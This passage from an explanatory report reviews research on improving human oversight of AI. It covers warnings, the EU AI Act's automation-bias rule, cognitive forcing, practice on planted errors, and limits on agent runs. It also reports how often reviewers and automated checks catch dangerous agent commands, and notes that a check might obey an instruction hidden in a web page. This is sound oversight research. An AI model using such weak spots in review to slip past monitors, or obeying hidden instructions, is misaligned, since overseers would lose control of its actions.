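Better reviewing would not remove that company's incentive to release its model, but many errors in oversight come from how people review. Researchers have tested remedies ranging from a one-line warning to replacing the reviewer with software.

### Warnings

The easiest remedy is to tell reviewers that the AI makes mistakes. Vicente and Matute tested this in three experiments, reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. Participants pretended to be clinicians and classified pictures of tissue as positive or negative, depending on whether most cells were dark or light. For the first 60 pictures, most participants saw an AI's recommendations, which were wrong for all ten pictures of one borderline kind. Everyone then classified 25 more pictures without the AI.

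The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of picture that the AI got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages of two subgroups.

| Experiment | What people learned about the AI | Errors with the AI on | Errors with the AI off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | Nothing about its accuracy | 29% | 19% |
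| 2 | AI can be biased and make errors | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | AI can be biased and make errors | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | Same warning, but never had AI support | 4% (no AI) | 6% |

In the second experiment, warned people made significantly fewer errors than unwarned people. In the third, which used the same warning, the difference while the AI was on was only three points and could easily be due to chance. People who worked alone made far fewer errors than either group with AI support.

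Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning in their third experiment still helped once the AI was off. By then the unwarned group was still significantly worse than people who had worked alone, but the warned group no longer was. This is weak evidence, because the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other. Vicente and Matute also advise stating the error rate instead of the accuracy rate, but the groups given those rates did not differ significantly in the first experiment either.

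The effect may have been modest partly because people already knew roughly how reliable the AI was. After the third experiment, both groups estimated that it had been wrong about 20% of the time, close to the true figure of 17%. But they may not have realised that it was wrong only on borderline pictures. It gave the same answer for all 20 of those, so it got half of them wrong, but it got the other 40 pictures right. If people had been warned that it could not judge borderline pictures, they would have known when to ignore it, but none of the experiments tested such a warning.

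The warnings did little harm. In the first experiment, people who knew the error rate misclassified 7% of the borderline pictures that the AI got right, compared with 5% for people who knew nothing about its accuracy. Warnings might do more harm in a task that people do badly on their own, because people who rejected good advice would then be more likely to make a mistake.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

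European law also relies on awareness. Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk systems to enable overseers "to remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe this is the first rule of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* they criticise how it does so.

The Act names only automation bias, and its legislative history does not explain why. Reviewers can also trust an algorithm too little, and Laux and Ruschemeier worry that providers may design systems that encourage people to reject too many outputs. The harm from those wrong rejections would fall on the organisation using the system and the people it makes decisions about. The provision also omits sunk cost and familiarity, although familiarity could contribute to over-reliance.

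The duty also falls on the provider, who controls the interface and instructions, but not on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Deployers control many of the other causes of automation bias, such as workload and training. Article 26 requires them to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but does not mention bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts could plausibly read it as requiring deployers to make overseers aware of automation bias.

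Awareness of bias is a questionable goal. A lighter workload may reduce bias without making reviewers more aware of it, and reviewers who learn about the bias from a notice may not change what they do. In the third tissue experiment, people who had read such a notice still misclassified 32% of the pictures that the AI got wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier think a notice that changes nothing should not be enough, because Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective.

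A reviewer's bias is also hard to prove after the fact, because one decision rarely reveals it and people may disagree about the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system that its provider counts as fair if women's selection rate is at least 80% of men's. If the system selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 75%. An overseer who approves this list may be deferring to the machine, or may reasonably think that a difference of one person is weak evidence of unfairness.

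They propose that the technical standards accompanying the Act should refer to current research on how people work with AI, including all relevant biases. Standards are easier to change than the Act, though industry can have too much influence over them. There is still time to write them. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for some high-risk systems to December 2027 and for others to August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

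### Making reviewers think first

Another remedy, called cognitive forcing, is to make people think about a case before they can accept the AI's answer. For example, a radiologist might have to record her own diagnosis before she sees the AI's, or write down why the AI could be wrong.

In an influential early test, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. But people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome, as *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) recounts.

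Cognitive forcing doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three versions of cognitive forcing failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations, and they were particularly ineffective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Extra work can backfire if it comes at the wrong point, as when people who had to type a correction rejected fewer wrong figures.

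Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer clearly helps if the reviewer and the AI make different mistakes. Suppose the AI is right in 90% of yes-or-no cases, the reviewer alone is right in 80%, and their errors are independent. On average, they will disagree on 26 of every 100 cases, including eight of the AI's ten errors. The reviewer can then recheck those cases.

However, the AI is right in 18 of the 26 disagreements, so the reviewer has to settle more than 69% of them correctly to do better than the AI alone. If she always keeps her first answer, she will be right only 80% of the time. She also has to work through every case herself, which loses much of the time the AI was supposed to save.

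Making a judgement before seeing the AI's advice also does not guarantee that people will keep a correct answer. The pathologists who estimated the share of tumour cells made their own estimates first, yet they still sometimes abandoned correct ones.

An alternative is to make the AI's work easier to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task alone. For instance, a coding agent could show a failing test next to the change that fixes it. The reviewer could then run the test in a few seconds instead of rereading the whole program.

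### Practising on frequent errors

Practice with frequent faults and immediate feedback can counteract the low-prevalence effect, people's tendency to miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that short sessions with common targets and full feedback improved people's criterion (how readily they report a target), and that the improvement lasted when targets became rare again and the feedback stopped. Several other ways of changing the criterion failed.

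A company could do the same with planted errors. Before reviewing a day's outputs, a reviewer might spend ten minutes on a practice set in which half the outputs are faulty, seeing the right answer after each one.

If practice changes only a reviewer's criterion, she will also reject more sound work. The reviewer in the earlier example catches 50% of faults and wrongly rejects 5% of sound outputs. If practice moved her criterion to the neutral point without changing her sensitivity, she would catch 79% of faults and wrongly reject 21% of sound outputs. Among 1,000 outputs with 20 faults, she would catch about six more faults but wrongly reject 153 more sound outputs. The change would be worthwhile only if missing a fault did at least 26 times as much harm as rejecting a sound output.

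These experiments used visual search, not AI outputs, and the practice may help only with the kinds of error that a company plants. The closest result from AI oversight is the experiment in which programmers fixed more silent defects after feedback, but it had no comparison group that received no feedback.

### Limits and accountability

Remedies for escalation mostly come from business experiments. *Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared six techniques for reducing people's commitment to a failing investment. *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment* (Pala, Vriens and Vennix) describes all six. The last column of the table applies each technique to the engineer whose agent is migrating a database.

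| What the researchers did | Did people invest less? | A version for the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for the pros and cons of each option | No clear reduction | List reasons to continue and to halt |
| Asked for minimum targets that, if missed, would change the policy | Yes | Halt unless six modules work after $2,000 |
| Made failure less threatening | Yes | Promise that a failed run will not count against her |
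| Said that the decision would reveal their ability | No clear reduction | Say that her choice will show how skilled she is |
| Said they would be judged on how they decided | Yes | Assess how she estimated the odds |
| Said they would be judged on how their first investment turned out | No, it tended to increase | Assess whether the new database works |

These results suggest that people need a specific standard for failure, or less reason to defend themselves, because asking them to think harder isn't enough.

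However, the evidence on accountability is weak. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* lists one replication, by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2021), which did not reproduce the original effects with either a close copy of the procedure or a stronger version. *Process Accountability, Information Search, Time* suggests that judging people on their process takes time to reduce escalation, so a short experiment could miss the benefit. In *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) found that judging people on process rather than outcomes improved their judgment in fairly simple tasks but not in more complex ones.

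Minimum targets, which the failed replication did not test, have support from another set of experiments. According to Pala and colleagues, Boulding and colleagues (1997) tested five ways to stop managers from persisting with failing new products. The most effective were fixing a stopping rule in advance and giving the later decision to someone else. Better information did not help, because managers interpreted it to justify continuing.

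Pala and colleagues' own experiment partly contradicts that last result. Students supported a supermarket strategy, learned that it was going badly, and then chose how much more to invest, up to €1 million. They invested €624,000 on average without help, €489,000 after seeing a list of factors that affected the business, and €433,000 after seeing a diagram of how those factors influenced one another. Only the diagram's effect was statistically significant, and the overall comparison of the three groups narrowly missed the usual threshold.

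A good time limit depends on how much each failed hour should lower the engineer's estimate of the agent's chance of success. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the agent has a 50% chance of being able to fix a bug and, if it can, a 50% chance of fixing it in each hour it works. The fix is worth $400, and each hour costs $50. The chance of success in the next hour is 25% at the start, 17% after one failed hour and 10% after two. A third hour would therefore bring in $40 on average, less than it costs, so the engineer should set a limit of two hours, which she can work out before spending anything.

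A strict limit can also stop a run that has become more promising. If the agent has traced the bug to a single line after two hours, it might have a 60% chance of fixing it in the next hour, and stopping would give up an expected $190. The company could instead pause the run at the limit and require a new decision about whether to continue. Agent software can enforce limits on cost or steps, but none of the escalation trials described here tested whether such limits improve people's decisions about AI.

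### Giving the decision to someone else

If people persist because they want to justify their own choices, someone who did not make those choices should find it easier to stop. This reasoning depends on Staw's finding about responsibility, which later researchers have only partly reproduced. FORRT also lists Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022), which directly tested changing who is responsible, and records the result as mixed.

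In a working organisation, Dunegan found conditional support for separating the first decision from later ones, but no support for reducing the risk attached to failure. A technique similar to the latter had worked in Simonson and Staw's study.

A new person may also feel bound by the first person's choice. Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky (2009), in *Vicarious Entrapment*, ran three experiments in which students took over a decision that had turned out badly. In the first, students who imagined the earlier decision-maker's thoughts and feelings put more money into a failing division than those who tried to be objective. In the second, students who took a manager's perspective gave a larger pay rise and more holiday to a poorly performing employee the manager had hired. In the third, economics students who had just written about working with others invested more in the failing division than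 those who had written about working alone.

The experiments had only 55, 54 and 33 participants, and the first two results barely reached statistical significance. Taking a manager's perspective may also make people kinder in general, which could explain the generous pay rise. Gunia and colleagues never compared the new decision-maker with the original one, so replacing the decision-maker could still reduce escalation, even if a sense of connection weakens the benefit.

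For an agent run, this suggests giving the decision to someone outside the team. That person could see the log, the remaining cost and the known problems without hearing how hard the first engineer worked. However, an outsider would need time to understand the run and may miss signs of progress that the first engineer would recognise. She will also still need to know about past spending if it affects the remaining budget.

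### Fewer and weightier approvals

Reviewers have limited attention, so an agent that asks about fewer actions gives them more time for each. Suppose a programmer has ten minutes to review an agent's 500 actions. If she reviews them all, she has 1.2 seconds for each. At the rate in OpenAI's snapshot, the agent would ask about only 36, and she would have 17 seconds for each. If it asked only about irreversible actions, and these made up 0.8% of the total, it would ask about four, and she would have two and a half minutes for each.

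A filter that shortens the list of actions shown to a reviewer may leave out one that she should have seen. The catch rate of Anthropic's testers fell from 17% to 5%. If the number of prompts caused that fall, and a shorter list kept reviewers at the early rate, the list would need to include only 29% of dangerous commands to match the 5% rate for a full list. A good filter should manage that easily, but 17% is still a poor catch rate.

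Companies can also ask people to approve larger decisions, such as plans, which Claude Code users reject far more often than commands. But a sensible plan can still lead to a dangerous command, so companies still need to limit what the agent can do. None of the experiments described here varied the number or size of approvals while keeping the agent's work the same.

### Automated checks

Software doesn't get tired or bored. In Anthropic's test, an automated check blocked 89% of dangerous commands, whereas people refused 13.6%. Adding a person after the check would have lowered the share of dangerous commands that got through only from 11.0% to 10.4%. People might do better if they saw only the few commands that were hardest for the check to classify.

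Automated checks also wrongly reject sound work, as the language models that reviewed restaurant recommendations did. These errors may matter less if the agent can try another way than if a person has to sort out every rejection. A more serious problem is that a check built on the same model as the agent might make the same mistakes. If the agent accepts a persuasive instruction hidden in a web page, the check might accept it too.

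A person could still decide what the check should block and look at samples of what it allows. That would move people from real-time oversight to slower review, which would give them time to plant errors and find out what the check misses.

### Do language models share the biases?

Replacing a reviewer with a language model won't prevent escalation if the model is also influenced by past investment. *CogBias* (2026) cites work by Malberg and colleagues (2024) in which models recommended continuing failing projects when the prompt mentioned sunk costs, even if stopping had the better expected value. Other studies have found no such effect, or found it only in certain situations.

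Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, gave Staw's investment task to OpenAI's model o4-mini. When it acted alone, the model cut its losses, giving a failing division $4.65 million of a new $20 million budget if it had chosen that division itself and $5.18 million if a predecessor had. Staw found that people gave more to a failing division if they had chosen it themselves.

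The same model also advised a fictional executive. In 500 attempts, it never supported his plan to put more money into a failing division. But it supported reinvesting in a successful division only 5.6% of the time, so it may have rejected these plans for reasons unrelated to failure.

Barkett and colleagues found much more escalation in two other situations. When two copies of the model discussed the investment as equals, they escalated the commitment in 99.2% of decisions, compared with 46.2% when one copy decided and the other only advised. In a separate test, the model played an executive who had championed a failing division for over 20 years, and it gave that division 69% of the new money on average.

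That second test is not clear evidence of a sunk-cost effect. The executive owned stock options tied to the division, feared for his job, was getting divorced and had a child's university fees to pay. His options and his job gave him reasons to care about the division's future, regardless of what he had already invested. The prompt also told the model to play a leader confronting sunk costs, so it may simply have acted out the character.

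*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (September 2026) found no sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120B, whether the choice to continue a project was presented as a routine task or as an explicit psychology experiment, and whether the project was familiar or invented. Mentioning past investment never changed the model's rate of continuing by more than 1.9 percentage points, compared with about 35 points for people.

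Jev returns a probability for each option and selects the more likely one. In the October 2026 experiments for *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, past spending changed Jev's probabilities but never its decision. In the original aeroplane story, Jev gave investing a 1% probability without past spending and 6% or 7% with it, depending on the order of the answers. In a rewritten version, the probability rose from 0% to about 9%.

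In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) asked agents to answer questions by searching small collections of invented documents. Each agent started with either a record of ten steps that followed a dead end or, for comparison, an equally long record of searches through irrelevant documents. Xiao and Yu then counted how often the agents found a more productive line of search.

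Eight of the nine models changed direction less often after the dead end than after the irrelevant searches. For seven of them, the difference was 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points. The eighth, Qwen3-Next, changed direction in 87% of trials after the irrelevant searches but only 23.5% after the dead end. In a further comparison, it made no detectable difference whether the prompt described the earlier work as the agent's own or another assistant's. This is evidence against self-justification as the explanation, though people can also be influenced by other people's sunk costs.

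### Why the results differ

Some of these tests made a change of decision very unlikely. The prompts for gpt-oss-120B stated that continuing had poor prospects and that stopping was more cost-effective, so even a moderately biased model might choose to stop every time. To detect such a bias, researchers would need to use projects that the model continues about half the time when nothing has been spent.

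The experiment cannot show whether past spending multiplies the odds of investing or adds a fixed amount to the probability, and the difference could change a decision. In the original story, past spending multiplied Jev's odds of investing by six or more, but from a starting probability of only 1%. If the same multiplication applied to a project that started at 30%, the probability would rise to over 70% and the decision would change. If past spending instead added about six percentage points, the probability would rise to 36% and the decision would stay the same.

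The form of the past investment matters too. In the tests of gpt-oss-120B, it was a sentence in a short story. For Xiao and Yu's agents, it was ten recorded searches that suggested an obvious next one. The prompt also told agents to continue where they had left off. After a dead end, following that instruction could mean continuing the same line of search, whereas the irrelevant searches left no line of search to continue. Some agents may therefore have persisted because they were following the instruction, not because of the work already done.

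Language models can also repeat themselves just because they tend to copy earlier text. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested small models that use software tools and found that a record of a failed command made them more likely to write the same command again. Telling them not to repeat themselves did not solve this. An agent that keeps trying the same failed command could seem to be honouring a sunk cost, even if the amount spent doesn't influence it.

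Familiar test questions are also a problem because a model may have learned the right answers from its training text. Jev answered a famous probability question correctly in all 500 attempts but got a rewritten version wrong in all 500. Memorization cannot easily explain why gpt-oss-120B showed no sunk-cost effect, since it showed none with invented projects either.

Because of these differences, a model deciding whether a run continues may be less likely to persist if it reads a short summary of the remaining cost and the odds of success than if it reads the agent's whole log. But the summary should include what has already failed. In *Feedback That Backfires*, deleting the failed attempt and starting again was the worst approach tested, because it recreated the conditions that had led to the failure.

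Instructions to think critically don't help every model. In a separate experiment, Xiao and Yu gave agents a wrong answer at the start and told some of them to look for evidence against their leading hypothesis. The instruction raised accuracy by 23 percentage points for Qwen3-Next and 30 for GLM-5, but lowered it by 10.5 for MiniMax M2.5, even though MiniMax opened more of the documents that contradicted the wrong answer.
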